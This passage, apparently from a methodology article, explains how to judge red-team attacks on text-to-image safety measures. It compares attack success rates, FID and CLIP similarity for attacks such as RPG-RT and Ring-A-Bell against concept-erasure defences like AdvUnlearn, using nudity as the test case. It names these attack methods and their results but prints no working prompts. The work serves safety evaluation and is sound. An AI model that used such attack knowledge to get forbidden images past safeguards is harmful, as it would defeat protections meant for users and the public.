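Wang and colleagues measure three kinds of variety separately. They compare the wording of prompts by counting shared phrases, the meaning of prompts with text embeddings, and the images with DreamSim, a model that measures how similar two pictures look. They also train their own red-teamer with a reward for each kind. The image reward is higher the less a new picture resembles a pool of earlier ones, so a newly worded prompt that produces a familiar picture gets a lower image reward.

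High image diversity is of little use if the varied images aren't violations. A tester should calculate diversity for the violations alone as well as for all returned images, and use the same number of images for each attack.

It also helps to compare the average similarity of images from the same prompt with that of images from different prompts. If the two averages are nearly equal, changing the prompt adds little variety beyond what fresh noise provides. If both are high, the attack produces much the same image whatever the prompt.

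Varied images can come from a single weakness. Suppose a prompt filter fails to recognise one unusual word for "bicycle". That gap could let through images of bicycles with a postman, in a school yard and on a canal bridge, and the set would have a high Vendi score. Adding the word to the filter would stop them all. To count distinct failures, the developer needs to group the violations by what would fix them, then repeat the test after each fix to see which remain.

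## Low attack success caused by broken or unrelated images

A low ASR can be as misleading as a high one. Suppose an attack on the bicycle-free generator has an ASR of 1%. The safety measures may be working well, but there are three other possible explanations:

- Concept erasure damaged the generator, so it can no longer draw a postman or a bakery, let alone a bicycle.
- The altered prompt is nonsense to this generator, although it might work on another one.
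- The generator drew a bicycle, but the picture is so degraded that the detector missed it.

If the prompt or the detector caused the low attack success rate, a better one could reveal many more violations. A damaged generator may be unable to draw bicycles, but the developer would have to repair it before anyone could use it, and the repair might restore that ability.

### Seven attacks on two erased models

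Cao and colleagues ran seven attacks on two concept-erasure methods, AdvUnlearn and DUO, using requests for nudity:

| Attack | AdvUnlearn: ASR | CLIP similarity | FID | DUO: ASR | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.25% | 0.49 | 185.75 | 18.42% | 0.65 | 92.48 |
| P4D-N | 0.67% | 0.47 | 174.48 | 4.63% | 0.60 | 109.79 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.74% | 0.54 | 173.26 | 11.30% | 0.72 | 85.72 |
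| MMA-Diffusion | 0.95% | 0.54 | 166.85 | 9.65% | 0.73 | 85.38 |
| P4D-K | 0.98% | 0.51 | 161.01 | 6.95% | 0.72 | 94.64 |
| FLIRT | 1.93% | none | 176.83 | 12.28% | none | 109.04 |
| RPG-RT | 40.35% | 0.64 | 77.19 | 47.05% | 0.70 | 74.48 |

Six of the attacks on AdvUnlearn had an ASR below 2%. Their FIDs were between 161 and 186, and the five reported CLIP similarities were about the same as for unrelated images. The sixth, FLIRT, has no similarity score because the researchers ran it on groups of five requests. AdvUnlearn never blocks a request, so missing images can't explain these scores.

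RPG-RT had an ASR of 40.35% on the same model, with 1,150 violations in 2,850 attempts and at least one for each of the 95 requests. A tester who used only the other six attacks would have concluded that AdvUnlearn had almost eliminated nudity.

Some of the 1,150 violations may be false positives, because RPG-RT trained against NudeNet, the detector that labelled them. Its similarity of 0.64 was also slightly below the 0.65 that Cao and colleagues consider too low. But its FID was less than half that of any other attack, so its images as a set were much closer to the references.

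The CLIP similarities for the other attacks also call for some caution, because one or more may be copying errors. MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt have identical scores on AdvUnlearn (0.5354), and P4D-N has identical scores on AdvUnlearn and another defence (0.4701). The FIDs are all different and support the same conclusion.

Separate evidence indicates that AdvUnlearn leaves the content in the model. *BARRIER* (2026) reports ASRs for three attacks on AdvUnlearn: 0% for Ring-A-Bell, 3.40% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 66.31% for CCE. CCE couldn't have recovered nudity from a model that had lost the ability to draw it, although it isn't a realistic threat to a commercial product because it needs access to the model's internals.

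### Prompts that fail on one model

The Ring-A-Bell results help to separate a bad prompt from a damaged model. The prompts were almost certainly the same on several systems, but the results were very different:

| Safety measure | ASR | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-strong (guidance) | 72.46% | 0.66 | 63.78 |
| ESD (concept erasure) | 31.05% | 0.62 | 97.13 |
| AdvUnlearn (concept erasure) | 0.25% | 0.49 | 185.75 |

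The prompts clearly work on related models, but they may be meaningless to AdvUnlearn. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvUnlearn and applied it to the text encoder. ESD normally changes the network that removes the noise and leaves the text encoder alone.

Ring-A-Bell's prompts weren't adapted to AdvUnlearn's new encoder. An unnatural string of words that the old encoder associated with nudity could produce almost anything with the new one. AdvUnlearn also trains on attack-like prompts, so it may have learned to map them to other content, as its developers intended. Either way, the low ASR shows that these prompts fail but is weak evidence about other prompts.

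*M-ErasureBench* (2025) examines concept erasure more widely and similarly concludes that current methods mainly disrupt the link between text and image rather than fully remove the content. It tests models with ordinary text and with two kinds of input that bypass the wording.

A tester can check for this problem by giving the altered prompts to the undefended model. If its images are also unrelated to the requests, the prompts are the cause. If its images match the requests but the target system's images don't, the safety measure caused the difference, and the tester still has to find out whether it made the images safe or broke them.

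### Safe images also differ from the references

A working model can also have high FID and low CLIP similarity, because the reference images for a forbidden request mostly show the forbidden content, and a correct safe response will look less like them. For example, if the original request is for a nude person in a doorway, a picture of a clothed person in the same doorway is a success for the developer but will have lower similarity than a violation would.

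The DUO results give some idea of how large this drop needs to be. SneakyPrompt had an ASR of 11.30% and an average similarity of 0.7213. Even if every violation had a perfect similarity of 1, the images labelled harmless would need an average of

$$\frac{0.7213-0.1130\times 1}{1-0.1130}\approx 0.69$$

According to the detector, most of the images on DUO were therefore harmless, but they were still much more similar to the references than unrelated pictures are. A model can apparently remove nudity and keep the rest of the scene, so safety alone probably doesn't explain why the similarities on AdvUnlearn were around 0.5.

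This comparison isn't controlled because SneakyPrompt's prompts differed between the two models, with an average perplexity of 1,333 on AdvUnlearn and 296 on DUO. NudeNet may also have missed violations in DUO's images, which would raise the measured similarity between the "harmless" images and the references.

Some developers deliberately replace the whole picture. In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) retrained the decoder, which produces the final pixels, to turn unsafe content into a blank image. They report a CLIP score of 16.5 for unsafe prompts as a success. That is 0.165 on the usual scale, close to the average of about 0.15 for a photograph and a random caption. FID on these outputs would probably be terrible, even though the model would be working as intended. A tester should count these blank images as blocked attempts, because they are refusals.

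### Comparing with a harmless version of the scene

Changing the reference images makes it easier to tell a safe response from a broken one. The tester removes the forbidden part of each original request, keeps the rest, and gives the result to the undefended model. In the bicycle test, the harmless version would be a postman standing by a bakery window in the rain. The tester then compares the attack's images with both sets of references. These similarities are invented:

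| What the target system draws | Similarity to original references | Similarity to harmless references |
|---|---|---|
| The scene with the bicycle | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| The scene without the bicycle | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Grey smears | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| A sharp picture of a cat | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A safe response moves away from the original references and towards the harmless ones, while a broken or unrelated image is far from both. The two scores don't distinguish broken images from unrelated ones, so the tester still needs to check image quality separately.

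Giving the harmless requests to the target system also helps. If it draws the postman and the bakery properly, the altered prompts probably caused the bad images. If it produces smears again, the safety measure has damaged the model.

Another option is to compare only the harmless part of each image. Cao and colleagues' scoring model separates harmfulness from the rest of the scene, so the scene part should stay similar when a safety measure removes only the nudity. They haven't published scene similarities for AdvUnlearn. The model would also need testing on broken images first, because its training pairs came from ordinary images.

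*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee et al., 2024) uses questions about the image instead of a similarity score. A language model lists the physical things mentioned in a prompt, leaving out the erased concept, and a vision-language model checks whether each appears in the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Across celebrities, artistic styles and commercial characters, the original model scored 0.564, and the seven models with concepts erased scored between 0.497 and 0.601.

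Four of the erased models scored higher than the original. Moon and colleagues suggest this is because the original model also has to fit the erased subject into the picture. They left out sexual and violent content because it tends to affect the whole prompt, so it is hard to say what the harmless remainder is. Harmless reference images have the same limitation.

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that NudeNet and Q16 often classify the noise from a collapsed model as a safe image. They therefore use a vision-language model to label each image as safe, partial violation, full violation or not relevant.

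For example, two generators might each produce five violations in 100 images. The first also returns 90 safe images and five irrelevant ones, while the second returns five safe and 90 irrelevant. Both have an ASR of 5%, but the four labels show that only the first is a useful, well-protected model. Kil and colleagues designed these labels alongside their own erasure method, so it would be good for other researchers to test them against human judgements.

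### FID and CLIP score on ordinary prompts

Papers on concept erasure usually report FID and CLIP score too, but for images made from ordinary prompts. The aim is to check that the model is still useful. These figures answer a different question from FID and CLIP similarity on an attack's images:

| | Ordinary prompts | Attack outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompts | Captions of everyday photographs | Altered prompts seeking forbidden content |
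| Typical reference images | Real photographs | The undefended model's forbidden images |
| What a low FID suggests | The model is still useful | The attack recovered the requested content |

A developer wants a low FID on ordinary prompts but not on attack outputs. *BARRIER* reports that AdvUnlearn had an FID of 15.84 on ordinary prompts, compared with 14.13 for the original model, and a CLIP score of 0.293, compared with 0.313. Its FIDs for the failed attacks were much higher, at 161 to 186. Those FIDs used different prompts, different references and far fewer images than is usual on ordinary prompts, so they don't mean that AdvUnlearn's images are ten times worse. But the good scores on ordinary prompts rule out a complete collapse of the model.

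Even on ordinary prompts, what FID measures depends on the reference images. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) compares 5,000 images from the edited model with the unedited model's images, so its FID measures how much erasure changed the model. Moon and colleagues calculate FID against both real photographs and the original model's images. The two scores were 26.5 and 21.6 for a method called Selective Amnesia, and 14.2 and 4.5 for ESD.

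### The trade-off in the AdvUnlearn paper

Zhang and colleagues already showed in 2024 why erasure methods need a measure of usefulness. They calculated ASR with UnlearnDiffAtk, and FID and CLIP score with 10,000 ordinary captions:

| Model | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
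| ScissorHands | 7.04% | 128.53 | 0.235 |
| EraseDiff | 2.11% | 233.31 | 0.180 |

EraseDiff had the lowest ASR of the defences, but both it and ScissorHands produced similar images whatever the prompt, so the researchers left them out of their main comparison for nudity. EraseDiff's low ASR therefore reflects damage to the model, which a few ordinary prompts would have revealed.

A method's good usefulness score for one erased subject also doesn't carry over to another. When the researchers erased churches instead of nudity, EraseDiff had an FID of 17.46 and an ASR of 52%.

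Where the erasure takes place matters as well. Applying ESD to the text encoder reduced its ASR from 73.24% to 3.52%, but raised FID from 18.18 to 59.10. AdvUnlearn limits this damage by adding a second term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{erasure loss}+\gamma\times\text{change on ordinary prompts}$$

The second term is the average squared difference between the new model's noise predictions and the original model's. A larger γ preserves more of the original model's behaviour. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but raised ASR from 13.18% to 36.63%. The developers chose 0.3 for nudity, so AdvUnlearn's ASR partly reflects how much usefulness they were willing to lose.

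The choice of ordinary prompts also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues used 243 short prompts for photographs of everyday objects, after a language model had removed any that might lead to nudity. This filtering lowered ASR from 38.03% to 21.13% and raised FID only from 18.85 to 19.34. But it also means that training does the least to protect harmless scenes close to the forbidden subject, such as swimmers on a beach. The objects came from COCO, which also supplied the captions for the usefulness test, so AdvUnlearn may find that test easier than one with captions from a less similar source.

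### Damage close to the erased subject

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues more generally that tests based on COCO captions can miss damage to subjects closely related to the erased one, because most subjects in the captions have little to do with it. A generator with bicycles erased might score well on kitchens and dogs but draw motorcycles badly.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended*, looked for this kind of damage. They erased a subject, such as cats, then asked for similar ones, such as tigers, and used CLIP to check whether the images showed them. These are the average results for the original model and AdvUnlearn:

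| Relationship to the erased subject | Original model | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Looks similar | 85.0% | 64.3% |
| Similar artist's style | 69.0% | 27.4% |
| Belongs to the same broader group | 92.1% | 60.1% |
| Often paired with it, like sun and moon | 88.5% | 64.6% |

All five methods that Amara and colleagues tested, including AdvUnlearn, did worse than the original model on related subjects, and two of them, Receler and MACE, often produced images unrelated to the prompt. These results make local damage a plausible explanation for AdvUnlearn's low similarities in Cao and colleagues' tests, but they don't prove it, because the averages are for animals, objects and artists rather than nudity.

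The damage can affect things that share only one feature with the erased subject. When Moon and colleagues tested models with the yellow cartoon character Pikachu erased, the share of successful banana pictures fell from 80% to between 10% and 60%, depending on the erasure method. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) also tests neighbouring subjects and argues that erasing "car" should also erase more specific versions such as "red car".

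### What erasure benchmarks measure

Moon and colleagues' results for sexual, violent and otherwise unsafe content show how damage can distort a ranking by ASR. They used Ring-A-Bell for the attacks and Q16 as the detector. ImageReward estimates how well people would think an image matched an ordinary caption (higher is better). The last column covers the 100 words closest to the erased subject in CLIP's embedding space.

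| Model | ASR | FID, ordinary prompts | ImageReward, ordinary prompts | Related words drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6% | 13.2 | 0.17 | 61% |
| MACE | 36.0% | 22.2 | −1.40 | 13% |
| Receler | 38.9% | 15.9 | −0.07 | 33% |
| Selective Amnesia | 44.7% | 53.4 | −0.78 | 10% |

MACE had the lowest ASR of the seven methods, but it had the worst ImageReward by a wide margin. Receler's ASR was only three percentage points higher, and its images matched ordinary captions much better. A developer would probably prefer Receler.

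FID would have ranked the damage differently, since Selective Amnesia had a much worse FID than MACE but a better ImageReward. It therefore helps to measure both image quality and the match with the prompt. The last column is harder to interpret because some of the words closest to "nudity" may themselves be sexual, and erasure is partly meant to stop the model from drawing those.

In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) combine 12 erasure methods and nine measures in one software package. The measures include ASR for ordinary unsafe prompts and three attacks, FID and CLIP score on COCO, and the question-based TIFA. The paper reports large trade-offs between erasure and quality that had been hard to see because earlier papers tested their methods differently.

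Reporting FID and CLIP similarity alongside ASR would expose a model like EraseDiff. It might not explain results like those for AdvUnlearn, because the quality measures use different prompts from the attacks. The model could generate good images for COCO prompts and nonsense for every altered prompt, and the benchmark would still give it a low ASR and a good FID.

*Mosaic* (2026) comes closer to what a red-teamer needs because it uses the same generated images to score separately whether the erased subjects are gone, whether the rest of the original picture remains, and how good the image looks. Applying the same approach to an attack's outputs would distinguish a safe picture of the requested scene from an unrelated or broken one.

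### When the detector can't read the image

Degraded images can also lower ASR because the detector misses violations in them. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) found that NudeNet missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of violations, often because the image was low quality or the relevant body parts were small. Strengthening the attack brought the images closer to the forbidden content but also lowered their quality, so NudeNet missed more violations and the system looked safer than it was.

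Suppose a detector flags any image it scores at 0.5 or more. If a clear violation scores 0.8 and a very noisy copy scores 0.3, only the clear one counts toward the attack success rate, even though both show the same scene.

Degradation causes only some of NudeNet's misses. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that NudeNet missed 11.94% even on generated images with fairly simple content. A tester should therefore compare the miss rate on degraded images with the rate on clear images from the same generator before blaming image quality.

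Other detectors can make the opposite mistake. *Mind the Trojan Horse* suggests that poor image quality may have caused many false positives when the researchers used Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter as a detector. Two detectors could therefore give very different ASRs for the same broken images, and neither rate would be reliable.

Detector failure probably isn't the main reason for the low ASRs against AdvUnlearn. NudeNet flagged 1,150 of RPG-RT's images from the same model, so it could evidently detect violations in at least some of that model's output. It might still have missed violations in the other attacks' images if those were more degraded. To find out, people would need to check a random sample of the images NudeNet labelled harmless and record separately whether each one is safe, unrelated to the request or too broken to judge.

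## Reading the three measures together

An ASR, FID or CLIP similarity score can have several explanations on its own, but reading the three together rules some of them out. In the table below, "low" FID means close to what the undefended model would score against its own reference images. "High" CLIP similarity means well above what an image scores against the references for other requests. Fixed thresholds wouldn't work because both scores depend on the requests and the generator, and FID also depends on the number of images.

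| ASR | FID | CLIP similarity | Likely explanations | Check that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | Real violations that show the requested scenes, or a detector that wrongly flags harmless versions of them | People review a random sample of the flagged images |
| High | High | Low | Off-target violations, or garbled images that the detector flags | People record whether each flagged image shows the scene and whether they can make it out |
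| High | High | High | Repeated images, successes on only a few requests, or a generator with a different style | Measure repetition, count the successful requests, and compare both generators on harmless prompts |
| High or low | Low | Low | Images that suit the category but match the wrong requests | Compare each image with the references for every request |
| Low | Low | High | Safe versions of the requested scenes, or violations that the detector missed | People review a random sample of the images labelled harmless |
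| Low | High | Low | Prompts that fail on this generator, a damaged model, or a safety measure that replaces the whole picture | Give the altered prompts to the undefended model, and ordinary prompts to the target system |
| Low | High | High | A filter that let only a few images through | Check the bypass rate and recalculate FID with equal samples |

A low ASR needs the most extra evidence when FID is high and similarity is low. AdvUnlearn, a concept-erasure method whose images under attack fit this pattern, also does badly in a test of ordinary usefulness. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), it had the lowest average ASR of the methods compared, 0.4% against 67.6% for the unprotected model. But its CLIP score fell sharply and its score on TIFA, a question-based measure, fell by 17.3%. Some of its apparent safety may therefore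 come from damage to the model.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) includes a similar check for a new guidance method, reporting FID and CLIP score on 10,000 ordinary captions alongside the safety results. However, *SPQR* (2025) warns that a model with competitive FID and CLIP scores can still contain unsafe material that resurfaces after harmless further training, so a favourable result applies only to the version tested.

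### A procedure in order

The steps below start with the counts, because these show whether there are enough images for the later steps to be worthwhile.

| Step | What the tester does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count blocked attempts, harmless images and violations for every request | Published practice in red-teaming |
| 2 | Keep the requests for which every attack has images, and draw equal numbers of images | Equal numbers are published practice; limiting FID to shared requests is an inference |
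| 3 | Calculate an FID baseline from two halves of the undefended model's images | Published practice for other image sets; its use in red-teaming is an inference |
| 4 | Calculate a similarity baseline from mismatched pairs | Published practice for images and texts; its use for pairs of images is an inference |
| 5 | Measure repetition among the violations | The measures are published; applying them to the violations alone is an inference |
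| 6 | Have people review random samples of flagged images and of images labelled harmless | Published practice for flagged images; less common for the others |

The order of the steps is also an inference. Step 2 matters because small samples raise FID. Step 5 can use average pairwise similarity or the Vendi score.

### A baseline for FID

The lowest FID an attack could reasonably achieve is the FID between two sets of the undefended model's own images. To estimate it, the tester can generate ten reference images per request and put five in each set. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* already uses ten reference images per request, so this would need no extra images.

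Both halves must include images for every request, or the baseline will include differences between scenes. The tester then compares one half with an equal number of the attack's images. With 95 requests, each of the three sets would have 475 images.

*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) used this baseline to compare the training and test images in SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The FID between random subsets of the training and test images was much higher than the FID between two non-overlapping training subsets of the same size. For CIFAR-10, another image collection, the two FIDs were almost the same. Sampling error affects both comparisons equally, so the gap in SVHN indicates a real difference between its training and test images.

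A second reference point helps to interpret scores above the baseline. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) reports each FID beside two others, one between two batches of the same class and one between a healthy batch and a diseased batch. A red-teamer could similarly calculate the FID between the original references and images of the same scenes without the forbidden content. In the bicycle test, this would show how much FID rises when only the bicycle disappears.

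Some researchers divide the measured distance by the baseline. *HistoFID* (2026) does this for microscope images of tissue, after finding that the raw distance for the same comparison varied about thirtyfold across six image networks. *AdvFD* (2026) divides by the distance for real validation photographs, which is 1.68 with Inception features and 14.19 with DINOv2 features. A raw distance of 14 would therefore be excellent with DINOv2 but poor with Inception.

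These ratios are comparable only when the sample sizes are equal. Suppose an attack's images have a true FID of 20. If sampling error adds 5 to both the measured score and the baseline, the ratio is 25/5, or 5. If a smaller sample raises that error to 50, the ratio is 70/50, or 1.4, and the same attack looks far more faithful.

A ratio close to 1 doesn't prove that the images are good either. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the best generators now appear to get better FID scores than real validation photographs, although their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

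The tester should also repeat the split several times to see how much the baseline FID varies. If the FIDs of two attacks differ by less than that, the difference is poor evidence that one attack is more faithful. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measures another source of variation, the change in FID when one trained model generates new images from different starting noise.

### A baseline for CLIP similarity

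Published average CLIP similarities between unrelated images range from about 0.3 to 0.5, so each study needs its own baseline. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) built one for image-text pairs by combining 75 descriptions with images that didn't belong to them. It compared the similarities of these 22,200 mismatched pairs with those of the matched pairs.

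It expressed the difference as Cohen's *d*, which takes the spread of the scores into account:

$$d=\frac{\text{average for matched pairs}-\text{average for mismatched pairs}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is a large effect. If an attack's images have an average CLIP similarity of 0.70 to the references for their own requests and 0.60 to those for other requests, and the standard deviation is 0.05, *d* is 2. The same images appear in many mismatched pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and a significance test on them will overstate the certainty of the result.

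The mismatched pairs can also reveal when an attack's images don't depend on the request. For example, an attack that always returns a red bicycle against a white wall will have the same average similarity for matched and mismatched pairs.

The similarity of a request's reference images to one another marks the upper end of the scale. *DreamBooth* (2022), a method for generating new pictures of a particular subject, likewise treats the similarity between real photographs of that subject as an upper bound.

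### One test for each image

Even with good baselines, three separate averages can hide a complete failure. Suppose an attack on the bicycle-free generator returns three groups of 100 images. An image counts as on target if its CLIP similarity is at least 0.70, and as readable if a person can tell what it shows.

| Images | Detector finds a bicycle | CLIP similarity | On target | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
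| Mountain cycle races | Yes | 0.55 | No | Yes |
| The postman at the bakery without a bicycle | No | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| Smeared versions of the full scene | Yes | 0.74 | Yes | No |
| All 300 images | 67% | 0.69 on average | 67% | 67% |

No image passes all three tests, so the company hasn't seen a clear picture of the forbidden scene, even though ASR is 67%. Two-thirds of the images are on target and two-thirds are readable, but only the postman images are both. The average similarity of 0.69 also looks reasonable if unrelated images score 0.50 and reference images for the same request score 0.80 with one another.

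The tester can avoid this by applying all three tests to each image before averaging:

$$\text{joint success rate}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} v_{ij}\,s_{ij}\,q_{ij}$$

As before, there are *N* prompts with *K* attempts each, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the image is a violation. Similarly, $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the image shows the requested scene, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if it is readable. A blocked attempt counts as 0, so an attack can't gain by producing only a few easy images.

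The three separate rates don't determine the joint rate. It can be as high as the lowest of the three, and as low as their sum minus 200%, or zero if that is negative. For example, if each rate is 67%, the joint rate can be anywhere from 1% to 67%, but if each is 90%, the joint rate must be at least 70%.

A joint test of individual images can't include FID, because FID applies only to sets of images. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) attributes several apparent contradictions in earlier research to people treating the distance as a measure of individual image quality. People or a vision-language model must judge each image's readability directly instead.

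The joint rate can undercount successes because the automatic tests make errors. If each of the three tests recognises 90% of the images that should pass, and the errors are independent, only 73% of the images that should pass all three will do so. The joint rate also counts 100 copies of one picture as 100 successes, so the tester still has to measure repetition. A developer who forbids bicycles everywhere should leave out the condition about the scene.

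### How recent benchmarks combine measures

*JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, defines a successful attack similarly. The attempt must get past the prompt and image filters, and the image must be harmful and match the original request. However, the paper reports the bypass rate, an Align Score, ASR and human-verified ASR separately rather than applying these conditions together. The Align Score is the share of images that GPT-4o judges to match the original request.

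These are their results for 400 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, protected by a prompt filter and an image filter:

| Attack | Bypass rate | Align Score | ASR | Human-verified ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.00% | 30.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 30.09% | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 37.20% | 5.75% | 5.50% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.75% | 58.42% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 35.00% | 0.50% | 0% |

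DACA has the highest ASR, while MMA-Diffusion has the highest Align Score. It is impossible to tell which attack succeeded more often under the paper's own definition. ASR counts prompts, whereas most of the percentages fit an Align Score calculated from ten images for each prompt that got past the filters. For DACA, 228 prompts got past the filters and 33 counted as successes. The images that matched their requests could all have come from the other 195 prompts, so DACA's joint success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 8.25%.

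In this benchmark, human review lowered ASR by at most half a percentage point, or two prompts out of 400, for any attack on any of the seven generators. The detector was GPT-4o. In a separate test on about 11,400 images that people had labelled, it caught 86% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones, while the older detector Q16 caught 41% and wrongly flagged 6%.

The choice of alignment measure matters too. Jin and colleagues also report a similarity score from BLIP, another model that relates images to text. On four of the seven generators, Ring-A-Bell had the best BLIP score of the five attacks but the worst Align Score. Only two or three of its prompts got through on each of those generators, so both scores are very uncertain.

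In *JANUS*, Zheng and colleagues also define success as requiring both similarity and harmfulness, but the ASR they report leaves out the similarity threshold. They give average similarity separately as a CLIP score, along with an "NSFW score" that measures how explicit or harmful the images are.

They added the NSFW score because CLIP is too coarse to show whether an image is unsafe. A picture of a clothed person can match the text "a nude person" quite well. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, SneakyPrompt had a much higher CLIP score than PGJ (0.32 against 0.23) but almost the same NSFW score (0.28 against 0.27). The two scores therefore measure different things, but they are averages, so they don't show how many images were both harmful and on target.

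The same results list a CLIP score of 0.00 for an attack called MMP. None of its prompts got past the text filter, so there were no images to score. A dash would be clearer, because a reader could take the zero to mean that the images were very unfaithful.

### Good FID with a faulty detector

Cao and colleagues' results on DALL·E 3 show that FID can't correct every problem with ASR. RPG-RT had by far the highest ASR, 31.33%, which is 94 violations if they made 30 attempts for each of the ten requests, as in their other tests. It also had the best FID, 192.11, compared with 248.92 to 378.65 for the three other attacks. Its FID was also the best on the two other commercial services, at 160.88 on Leonardo.ai and 237.14 on Stable Diffusion XL.

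The attack that produced the most violations therefore also seemed the most faithful to the requests. But when Kharlapenko and colleagues later ran the method on DALL·E 3, a detector calibrated against human labels found violations in only 3 of 990 images.

FID can't show whether the detector flagged harmless images, because its calculation doesn't use the detector's labels. If all 94 flagged images were harmless, RPG-RT's FID would still be 192.11. CLIP similarity has the same limitation. Harmless images can score well on both measures, for example if they show a clothed person in the requested setting.

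The later run doesn't prove that the original 94 images were false alarms, because the two tests differed in more than the detector. People would have to review those images to find out, which is a small job.

### How many images people should review

Reviewing flagged images shows how many are false alarms. To find missed violations, reviewers need a second random sample, drawn from the images the detector labelled harmless. If they find none in that sample, the rate of missed violations could still be above zero, but a larger sample lowers the plausible maximum.

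If a share *p* of the images are violations, the chance of finding none in *n* independent images is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 0.05 becomes 0.01 and the 3 becomes about 4.6.

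| Images reviewed, no violation found | Upper limit, 95% confidence | Upper limit, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Suppose reviewers confirm ten violations among the flagged images, and the detector labels another 2,000 images harmless. The reviewers check 300 of those at random and find no violations. Up to 1% of the 2,000, or 20 images, could still be violations, so the true total could be as high as 30. To lower the limit to ten missed violations, they would have to check about 600 images and still find no violations. If they find one violation, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, and if they find two, it becomes about 6.3.

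The limit is not an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that treating it as one can make side effects seem more common than they are. It also says that the rule works for subgroups, but each subgroup has a smaller sample. If 300 reviewed images are split equally among five categories, the limit is 1% overall but 5% for each category.

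*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thorough the search for side effects was. In red-teaming, the limit covers only violations that reviewers would recognise, so blurred images and vague definitions of a violation weaken it.

The images must also be independent. If each prompt either always produces a violation or never does, 300 images from ten prompts amount to only ten observations. The limit is then 26% of prompts instead of 1% of images. Reviewing one image from each of many prompts is therefore more informative than reviewing many images from a few prompts.
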